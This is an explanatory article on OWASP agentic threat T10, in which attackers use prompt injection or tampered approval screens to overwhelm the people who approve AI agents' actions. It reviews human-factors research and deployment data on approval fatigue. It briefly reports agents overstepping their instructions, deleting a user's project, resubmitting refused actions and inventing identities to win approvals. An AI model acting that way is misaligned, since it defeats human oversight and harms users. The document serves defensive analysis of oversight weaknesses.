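# Overwhelming the human reviewers of AI agents (OWASP agentic threat T10)

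## What OWASP says about the threat and how to counter it

Overwhelming the human in the loop is a security threat to AI agents. An attacker overloads the people who approve an agent's actions, so that they let a harmful action through along with the harmless ones. The name comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation best known for its list of the main security risks in web applications. Its Agentic Security Initiative published a catalogue of threats to AI agents, *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations*, in February 2025. The current edition, version 1.1 from December 2025, lists 17 threats, and this one is T10.

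Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe version 1.1 as a "minor update" in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and report that products from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft now cite or embed the catalogue. All three help lead the initiative, so this is the initiative's own account of its influence. If it is right, the wording of an entry like T10 reaches many people who build and defend agents and have no other connection with OWASP.

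An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan steps and carries them out through tools such as a shell, an email account or a payment system. Many agents pause before some steps to send a person an approval request, which describes one proposed action and asks the person to allow or refuse it. For example, a coding agent about to delete a folder might show the command and wait for an answer. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop, or HITL.

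OWASP relies on human review throughout the catalogue. It recommends two checks against tool misuse: explicit user approval whenever a tool call involves financial, medical or administrative functions, and human review before AI-generated code runs with elevated privileges. It also recommends human confirmation of high-risk actions to counter agents that pursue the wrong goals. Each of these recommendations adds requests to a reviewer's queue and fails if the reviewer has stopped reading them.

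An attacker without access to the queue can still fill it through prompt injection, which uses instructions hidden in content an agent reads to divert it from its user's task. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text, so an agent that opens an invoice or a web page may follow a sentence planted there as though its user had written it. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) distinguishes direct injections, which overwrite the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), from indirect ones, which arrive through outside sources. Anyone who can get the agent to read a document can attempt an indirect injection.

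### What T10 covers

OWASP gives two definitions of T10 that differ in scope. In the catalogue's summary table, T10 applies to any system with human oversight and decision validation, and the attacker aims to "exploit human cognitive limitations or compromise interaction frameworks". The longer entry covers only multi-agent systems, in which several agents work together, and attributes the weakness to scale. It says people cannot keep pace with the agents' operations, which leads to "rushed approvals, reduced scrutiny, and systemic decision failures". The broader definition seems better because, although more agents can produce more requests, a single agent can also make enough requests to overwhelm a reviewer.

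OWASP follows its definition with three scenarios. In one, the attacker compromises the interface between the agent and its reviewer, adds artificial context and obscures critical information. Even a reviewer with only one request and plenty of time would decide badly, because the description of the action on the screen is misleading.

The scenario that matches the threat's name is cognitive overload, in which the attacker combines excessive tasks, artificial time pressure and complicated decisions until tired reviewers rush their approvals. A few very complicated decisions with a false deadline might work too, without a flood of requests.

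In the remaining scenario, the attacker wears down trust by gradually introducing inconsistencies. Reviewers become unsure how to validate decisions, and oversight becomes less effective. OWASP does not say what the attacker gains. Presumably, reviewers who have seen many odd but harmless results start to ignore warnings, or they reject so much legitimate work that someone turns the checks off.

Flooding is therefore only part of T10, although both of the catalogue's worked examples are about it. In the clearer one, a company uses an agent to extract information from expense claims and route them through its financial workflow. An attacker uses a prompt injection to make the agent escalate thousands of low-priority approval requests. The reviewers begin approving requests by reflex, including high-impact fraudulent transactions.

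The other example is a hypothetical home-security system in which agents monitor the cameras. Attackers manipulate the inputs or stage events, and the agents send human reviewers a flood of false alerts. OWASP distinguishes this from ordinary alert fatigue in IT departments because agents can escalate false positives on their own. The reviewers' mistake here is overlooking a real alarm, rather than approving something they should have refused, as in the expense case.

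Suppose a reviewer handles 60 approval requests in an eight-hour day, one of them a fraudulent claim. That leaves 8 minutes for each, enough to open a receipt and compare it with the company's policy. An attacker then floods the queue by causing the agent to send 2,000 more requests. The reviewer now has 14 seconds for each, which is too short to make that comparison, and keeping to 8 minutes would turn one day's queue into about 34 days of work. The fraudulent claim is no more convincing than before, and a careful reader would still catch it, but it is now one request in 2,060 instead of one in 60.

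### Playbook 5

OWASP sorts its countermeasures into six playbooks, each with a proactive step (prevention), a reactive step (response) and a detective step (monitoring). Playbook 5 covers T10 and the related threat of human manipulation. Most of its measures against overload are in the proactive step.

Two of the measures control which requests a person sees, and when. The first is to order the review queue by risk, using what OWASP calls AI trust scoring, so that reviewers are still fresh when they reach the most dangerous requests. The second is to approve low-risk actions automatically and reserve human review for high-impact ones. The summary table describes a more elaborate version, in which the threshold for human intervention changes with risk, confidence and context.

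If the scoring in the invented example recognised 1,900 of the 2,000 extra requests as low-risk, the reviewer would face 160 requests and have 3 minutes for each. This large improvement depends entirely on the score, and a fraudulent claim that scored low would go through without human review. The playbook gives no method for computing the score and no advice on protecting it from the injected text that caused the flood.

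Frequency thresholds are a blunter measure that caps the number of notifications, requests and approvals an agent can generate in a given time. OWASP separately lists limiting notifications to prevent cognitive overload, which amounts to much the same thing. It doesn't specify what should happen to requests above the cap. If the system runs them unreviewed, an attacker can use the cap to bypass the reviewer. If it holds or refuses them, genuine work stops. For example, with a cap of 100 requests a day, a flood spread evenly over the day and requests taken in order of arrival, only about three of the 60 genuine requests would reach the reviewer. The attacker would get no fraud past the reviewer but would still halt most of the company's expense claims. A cap therefore also needs some form of risk ranking, or separate limits for separate sources.

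AI-assisted explanation summaries are meant to make each decision quicker and better informed. OWASP suggests that mechanistic explainability, which tries to account for a model's output from its internal computations, could help produce them at scale. A reviewer with 14 seconds would read a summary before a receipt. However, the playbook doesn't require a separate system to write the summary. If the compromised agent writes it, the attacker can influence how the reviewer sees the request, as in the interface scenario.

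Adaptive workload distribution spreads reviews over several people so that no one person tires. This helps with ordinary peaks but is less practical against a deliberate flood. In the example, restoring 8 minutes per request would take 35 reviewers instead of one, and the attacker can presumably add another 2,000 requests far more easily than the company can hire more reviewers. The last proactive item requires two agents to verify any change an agent makes to its own operational goals. This protects the agent more than the reviewer, though it might stop some floods at their source.

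For the detective step, OWASP recommends tamper-proof logs and real-time anomaly detection in decision workflows. It also recommends logging every case in which a person overrides the AI's recommendation and analyzing each reviewer's pattern of overrides. A reviewer whose overrides drop to zero on the busiest day of the month may well have stopped reading. In high-risk workflows, OWASP recommends flagging reversals, where reviewers first refuse an action and later approve it under suspicious conditions. This could expose an agent that resubmits the same request until someone gives in. These measures mostly catch a bad approval after the fact, so they help most where the company can still undo the action.

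The reactive step is the weakest part. It recommends checking that the agent's behaviour stays consistent with its goals and counting how often the agent asks to change them. Both items also appear word for word in Playbook 1, which covers attackers who manipulate an agent's reasoning, and the four items of the detective step repeat that playbook too. Neither reactive item helps a team whose review queue is filling up. The step doesn't mention pausing the agent, freezing approvals or tracing the requests to the document that caused them. The closest measure is in Playbook 3, where OWASP recommends automatically suspending AI processes that exceed set limits, but those limits concern computing resources, not human attention.

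Playbook 5 also contains no numerical thresholds and no test results. A team applying it must decide how many requests an hour are too many, what counts as low risk, and how long a reviewer should spend on a payment. Some of this is reasonable in a general catalogue, because a payments desk and a programmer's laptop need different limits. But without tests, a reader cannot tell which measures help most, or whether any of them help. The playbook in version 1.1 does not include batching (grouping several requests into one review), which often appears in lists of remedies for approval fatigue (the decline in attention that follows many approval requests).

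### Neighbouring threats and other lists

T15, Human Manipulation, also gets a person to do what the attacker wants, but it exploits the person's trust in the agent. In OWASP's example, a prompt injection makes a business assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user, who trusts the assistant, sends the money. One message is enough, even if the user is alert. OWASP's catalogue lists filters for manipulated responses and limits on the agent's ability to display links as defenses against T15, but neither would do much against 2,000 accurate but pointless review requests. The two threats overlap when an attacker tampers with the review screen, since that also deceives the reviewer.

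T4, Resource Overload, involves exhausting machine resources, namely processing power, memory and outside services. In the home-security example, a stream of false motion alerts can delay the agent's analysis of real events, which is T4, or overwhelm the people who read its alerts, which is T10. Buying more servers would help the agent but could make things worse for those people, because a faster agent processes more false alarms and passes more of them on.

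In December 2025, OWASP also released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter list of the most serious risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed. ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, resembles T10 but does not match it exactly. Sotiropoulos and colleagues summarise ASI09 as "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". The release-candidate wording that Sotiropoulos presents refers to deception, emotional manipulation and "fake explainability". In the accompanying example, a poisoned memory entry corrupts an assistant's check of a supplier payment. The assistant declares the payment safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and a finance operator approves a fraud.

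Like T10, ASI09 can end in a bad approval, but in these summaries the attacker deceives the reviewer, whatever the number of requests. ASI09 is therefore closer to T15, though it overlaps with T10 when a false presentation misleads someone who approves actions. It also exposes a risk in Playbook 5, which prescribes AI-written explanations to relieve tired reviewers, because an ASI09 attacker tries to forge persuasive explanations.

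Other papers define the scope of ASI09 differently. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes it as covering trust exploitation and "decision-fatigue attacks". *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of threats to the personal agent OpenClaw, places "consent fatigue" under human-agent trust exploitation, along with the opposite fault of an agent that takes sensitive actions without asking. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which codes 451 records against the Top 10, applies ASI09 more narrowly, to cases where a person over-relies on deceptive or incorrect agent output and takes the consequential action. An exhausted reviewer who approves an accurately described request would not obviously qualify under that rule. A count of ASI09 cases is therefore a poor estimate of how often T10 happens.

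The closest parallel to T10 outside OWASP is the entry for "Oversight Saturation Attacks" in *Securing Agentic AI*, a threat model from April 2025. In these attacks, attackers generate so many low-significance events, alerts or actions for review that they can't all be monitored. The entry is broader than T10 because it also covers attacks on automated monitoring systems. *Securing Agentic AI* classes the attack as denial of service and lists the manipulation of human trust separately, much as OWASP separates T10 from T15.

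Overload can also happen without an attacker. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025), which applies T10 to cars that agents help to drive, points out that poor reasoning, excessive uncertainty or over-caution can make an agent ask more than its user can answer. The user then gives rushed or inconsistent replies, one agent treats them as reliable input, and a second agent plans the driving around them. The resulting plan still looks structurally safe, so it tends to pass later checks with no sign that the user was overloaded.

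## Experiments on people who check automated systems

OWASP attributes T10 to human cognitive limits but doesn't say which limits, or how much they matter. Lack of time explains part of the threat. The experiments are relevant to the other cases, where a person has time to catch a harmful request but approves it anyway. Most predate AI agents and used simulated cockpits, browser warnings or images like those at airport security, so applying them to approval requests takes some judgement.

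### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking independently. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. If an agent pays a fraudulent expense claim without flagging it and a clerk therefore overlooks it in the day's records, the clerk makes an omission error. If the clerk approves the claim because the agent marked it as compliant, that is a commission error.

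*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students kept a moving circle on target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker, which happened 100 times in about 67 minutes. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions.

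Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average, they estimated the aid's accuracy at about 82%, below its actual 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors. Both kinds of error were more common among students who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the task.

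Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. The whole gain came from the 88 events where the aid worked, and the aided group did far worse when it failed. A company deciding whether to install such an aid might reasonably go by the average, but an attacker can aim for the cases where the aid fails.

Trained pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

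Skitka's report also describes an experiment that tested possible remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference to omission or commission errors, though the second person also had arithmetic problems to do. Telling students that they must verify every instruction didn't help, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining both kinds of error in advance cut commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with the usual training, but had no effect on omission errors.

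*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a primary means of reducing risk. Article 14 of the Act names automation bias and requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it. In Skitka's experiment, awareness removed about a third of the commission errors and none of the omission errors, so awareness alone looks like a weak safeguard. The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply by 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category, and so outside Article 14.

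Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain automation bias and complacency largely through attention. Complacency here means checking an automated system less than the situation calls for, usually because it has worked well so far. They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. A programmer who answers an agent's approval requests while working on something else has to divide their attention in much the same way.

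Mitchell and colleagues make this connection for AI agents. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. The paper cites research on experienced developers who take shortcuts when overseeing coding agents, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts look like automation bias, but the paper bases its argument on other people's studies and has no experiment of its own.

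Automation bias does not explain every case that OWASP puts under T10. In the home-security example, people who overlook a real alarm trust the system too little. Making reviewers more sceptical of the agent could therefore help prevent fraudulent approvals but make missed alarms more likely.

### Habituation to warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetition. It fell less when the warnings changed their appearance. This suggests that people start looking less closely almost at once, well before they could be tired, though a smaller brain response doesn't prove that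 they will make worse decisions.

Field data are more mixed. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. They clicked through about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox. So people do heed some warnings, even familiar kinds, and design or context seems to matter a great deal.

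Approval requests are probably nearer the bad end of that range. A browser warning appears when the software has detected a possible problem, whereas many agents ask for approval of routine steps and stop work until the user answers. A flood of harmless requests would make this worse by adding the repetition that produces habituation. This is an inference from research on warnings, though a small one.

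### Rare targets

A flood also makes harmful requests a smaller share of the total, as in the invented expense example. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested whether people miss targets more often when targets are rare, using images somewhat like those baggage screeners see. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that participants in that study missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep correctly answering "nothing here" end each search a little sooner, until they stop before they would have found the target.

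*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists studies that found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of cancer in mammograms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, report that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible. They describe several failed attempts to remove the effect, including making people wait before answering.

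*Hacking The Human*, the experiment closest to T10, tested the prevalence effect as a form of cyberattack. Participants did a simulated office job involving 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Everyone handled the same number of emails, so rarity made attacks more effective without the extra work that a real flood would add.

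Results from a baggage-screening game suggest that reviewers might miss far more when the things they are looking for are much rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The fraudulent claim in the flooded queue makes up about 0.05% of requests. The comparison is loose, because the game had 78 kinds of illegal item and the frequencies are for each kind separately. Players may have been watching for illegal items in general while neglecting the kinds they almost never saw.

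Fleck and Mitroff challenged the usual interpretation of the effect. They had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of other objects. Those who could not change their answers missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 31% when 2% did. Those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In many of the misses, people saw the tool but had already pressed the wrong button.

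This finding is less reassuring for approval requests, because an approved action often runs immediately and a reviewer who notices the problem a second later may be too late to stop it. It does suggest that a short hold or an undo button would let reviewers correct some bad approvals.

Speed may also matter. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 images a day, and cite a study in which rarity had no significant effect on their accuracy. Baggage screeners average 3 to 5 seconds per image. On pace alone, the reviewer with 8 minutes per claim is safer than the radiologist, and the flooded reviewer with 14 seconds falls between the radiologist and the screener. But the medical evidence is disputed. Rarity did affect the radiologists in the work cited by Becker and colleagues, while *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image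 Reading* found no rise in misses even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

Feedback is another complication. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had 106 people search for a letter T among Ls and told them after each trial whether they were right. They missed more targets when the share of displays with a T fell from 80% to 20%. Another 98 people did the same task without feedback. Their misses did not reliably increase when Ts became rarer, but they reported more targets that weren't there.

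Someone who approves an agent's actions seldom learns that a particular approval was a mistake, so Cox's result could mean that the rarity of bad actions impairs detection less in this work. But Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without giving feedback, possibly because they told participants in advance how common targets would be, so participants knew they were unlikely to find one. A reviewer who has approved thousands of requests without incident may feel just as sure that a bad request is unlikely. Becker and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Planting extra known targets among the real ones improved detection, apparently because it made targets seem more common.

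### Decision fatigue

OWASP calls the problem "decision fatigue", the idea that people decide worse after making many decisions. The best-known evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of Israeli parole rulings. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session and returned to about 65% after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to win parole, tended to come last before a break. Even taken at face value, the study shows tired judges refusing more often, while a T10 attack depends on tired reviewers approving more often. Supporters of the theory could argue that tired people choose the easiest answer, which with an agent is usually "allow".

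A common explanation for decision fatigue is ego depletion, the theory that acts of self-control use up a limited mental resource. Large replications have found little evidence for it. An earlier meta-analysis had put the effect at about 0.6 standard deviations. Hagger and colleagues (2016) ran the same test in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04. Vohs and colleagues (2021) used 36 laboratories and 3,531 people and found 0.06. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. These experiments used short tasks, so they don't show that someone can review payments for eight hours without getting worse, but they do make it unwise to base a defence on ego depletion.

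T10 can work without ego depletion. Lack of time, automation bias, habituation and the rarity of harmful requests could each lead a well-rested reviewer to approve one. There is also older evidence that attention declines during long monitoring tasks. In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. The explanation matters in practice because a rest break might restore a tired reviewer's attention but would not change how rarely fraud appears in the queue.

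### A test with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which concerns the company's coding agent, reports an experiment on approval requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

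Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop from 17% to 5% is large in relative terms and consistent with approval fatigue. But about 83% of the dangerous commands got through even early on, so an attacker would hardly need to flood reviewers like these with requests. If all 1,053 testers had performed at the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did. Decline during the session therefore accounts for roughly 4% of the 910 misses.

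The low early rate is harder to explain. Some testers may have trusted an agent that had been right so far. Others may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, since people who use Claude Code in their own work approve 97% of its permission prompts. Some may not have recognised the command as dangerous. Anthropic does not report a comparison group told to look out for dangerous commands. Such a group would have shown how many testers could spot one when they tried.

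The experiment has other weaknesses as a test of T10. Testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work, though knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. No attacker was flooding them with requests, adding false deadlines or disguising the command. These tactics would presumably make the task harder, so their absence may make the result too favourable to human review.

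The late-session figure needs particular caution because Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned how many prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one, or how many testers were in the early and late groups. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start. In that case, some of the difference between 17% and 5% would come from differences between testers, not from a change in their attention.

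Anthropic was also testing its own product. It published the result in a product announcement to support replacing most permission prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, preferably with developers working on their own projects. But even if those developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still approve nearly half of them.

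## What records from deployed agents show

The testers in Anthropic's experiment had little at stake in the code. Records of people using agents in their own work avoid that weakness, but they seldom show whether the approved actions were harmful. They also mostly cover ordinary use, in which nobody is trying to wear the reviewer down.

### Approval rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company took the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

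A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. Claude Code's users refuse about 30 requests in 1,000, so if harmful requests were that rare, nearly all of the refusals would have some other reason, such as a clumsy command or a change of mind. The harmful request might be among the 30 refused or the 970 approved, and the approval rate would be 97% either way.

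A more useful number is the miss rate, here the share of harmful requests that people approve. Calculating it requires knowing which requests were harmful, and examples from real work are hard to collect. Anthropic assembled only 52 real cases of Claude overstepping its instructions, from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Employees therefore stopped some of these actions, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

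The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. The refusal rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Reviewers could have become more careless, but the agent could also have become more reliable, or the mix of users could have changed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it measured the rate the same way both times.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic offers as evidence that they look at plans more closely. This is plausible, since a plan usually describes the whole job and comes before the work starts. But rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one, and a plan can be unsatisfactory without being dangerous, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands the same people would catch.

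Anthropic has more direct evidence of harm from sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, Claude had done something the user hadn't explicitly asked for that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4% for sessions where an automated classifier approved actions. The rate across all sessions is presumably much lower, because these had been flagged as suspicious. Even in the manually approved sessions, a person may never have reviewed some of the harmful actions, because users can set rules that let commands run without an approval prompt.

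### Turning the prompts off

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run almost any code. 62% of users had either turned off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

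The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people still see. Users who find prompts most tiresome have presumably turned many of them off, so the figure may understate how readily users let Claude act. Removing prompts also leaves many sessions with no reviewer to overwhelm, so an attacker who diverts the agent in one of them has to get past only the automated safeguards.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or having flaws that would let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. Six reports fall into both groups.

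In the 80 auto-approved cases, nobody reviewed the requests. Zhong and colleagues attribute the decision to skip review to approval fatigue, since users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. That is probably right for many users, but people also turn off protections for convenience. One user of the coding agent Cursor disabled its delete protection to let it clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

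The 31 cases with uninformative prompts have little to do with fatigue. Coding agents usually show the command they want to run, not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a project's Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. This resembles OWASP's compromised-interface scenario, except that no attacker has to tamper with the screen.

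These counts can't be read as rates, because people post about lost files far more often than about uneventful sessions, and 83 of the 290 reports describe a weakness without any demonstrated harm. The reports are more useful as evidence of severity. Recovery was impossible in 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether it was possible.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

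Approval fatigue would appear as a change over time, so the best records follow the same people for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does this for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes or just comment. The study covers pull requests that coding agents submitted to fairly popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub over about seven months of 2025. It concentrates on 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and together gave 11,429 reviews.

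The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of these people's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the share asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The rise was smaller between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half of the agents' changes, compared with 97% of permission prompts. The work also differs, because a pull request contains finished code that the reviewer can look at when convenient, while a permission prompt often holds up an agent in the middle of a task.

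Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer inline comments, which are notes on particular lines of code, down from 1.01 to 0.79 per review on average. Those whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose approval rate barely changed wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits the data best.

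The main rival explanation is that the agents' code improved and reviewers were right to approve more of it. Developers updated all four main agents in the data during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality.

Yu and colleagues compared these reviews with reviews of human-written code in the same projects. Approval of human code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agent code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers had evidently not become more lenient about everything. The rival explanation, that the agents improved, is also consistent with these figures, because better agents would raise approval of agent code alone. It is also consistent with the finding that the typical pull request stayed the same size, since code can improve without getting shorter.

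A better argument for habituation is that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and hardly at all with the date. If improvements in the agents explained the rise, approval should have risen with the date, because an update reaches experienced and inexperienced reviewers at about the same time. But each person's review count also goes up over time, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer tasks, and so received better code.

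The results are also less consistent across agents than the overall figure suggests. Approval rose clearly only for GitHub's Copilot, by 9.1 points. The estimates for Devin, Codex and Cursor were smaller or slightly negative, and none was distinguishable from zero. This could mean that Copilot improved more than the others, or that there were too few reviewers of the other three to detect a change.

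The comment data show that reviewers wrote less as they approved more, but not whether they read less. Reviewers could write less while reading just as carefully, because better code gives them less to comment on and approving a change usually takes less explanation than asking for a rewrite. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time a pull request spent waiting for someone to open it, so it doesn't measure reading time either. A better test would be to count the bugs in approved code, or to plant known faults and see whether reviewers miss more of them as they gain experience.

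Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they make permission decisions. They interviewed 18 and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests, and another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

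These answers support the idea that familiarity reduces attention. A better agent is a less likely explanation here, because people were describing how careful they were rather than the results of their reviews. Still, a person can become less careful for a good reason, such as long experience with a reliable tool. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher than a third, since people may not notice or admit it. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about permissions may also be overrepresented.

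About 77% of respondents said they check requests more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do, a dangerous request might stand out in a flood of harmless ones, and T10 would be harder to carry out than the expense example suggests. But people may be less selective than they believe, since most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

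Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because they may reflect only fatigue or a deadline. This is a problem for the trust scoring that OWASP recommends. If a system learned what is low-risk from past approvals, it would also learn from careless ones, and an attacker who succeeded in flooding reviewers with requests would add thousands of those.

### Deliberate flooding

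The closest precedent comes from login security. In September 2022, an attacker who had probably bought an Uber contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the contractor eventually accepted one, and the attacker then reached several internal systems.

Every request in this attack was illegitimate, unlike in the flooded expense queue, where a harmful request was hidden among harmless ones. Repeating the request helped the attacker because the contractor had to accept only once. If someone has a 5% chance of accepting each request, independent of their other answers, the chance of at least one acceptance in 20 requests is 64%. An agent that keeps resubmitting a refused action would have the same advantage, which strengthens OWASP's case for flagging reversals.

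There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker deliberately flooding the people who approve an AI agent's actions. In *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper from March 2026, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues expect attackers to design agent outputs that induce approval fatigue. But they call attacks on human overseers "more theoretical" than the better-understood attacks on agents, and "largely unexplored". Prompt injection played a part in 21 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, so attackers and security researchers are targeting agents. Zhong and colleagues don't list flooding the reviewer among the causes.

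WorkOS's *Approval fatigue is agent governance's next attack surface* (2026) asserts that attackers already exploit approval fatigue. WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software, cites as evidence a rule that an open-source threat-detection project added in March 2026. The rule looks for signs such as rapid repeated requests and language that plays down a risk. It shows that defenders are preparing for such attacks, but WorkOS doesn't cite an incident in which one occurred.

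The closest case involving an AI agent used social pressure. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* mentions a UK incident in which an agent invented identities to get people to approve things. Several invented people could wear a reviewer down, but that is closer to OWASP's T15, Human Manipulation, than to overwhelming a reviewer with requests.

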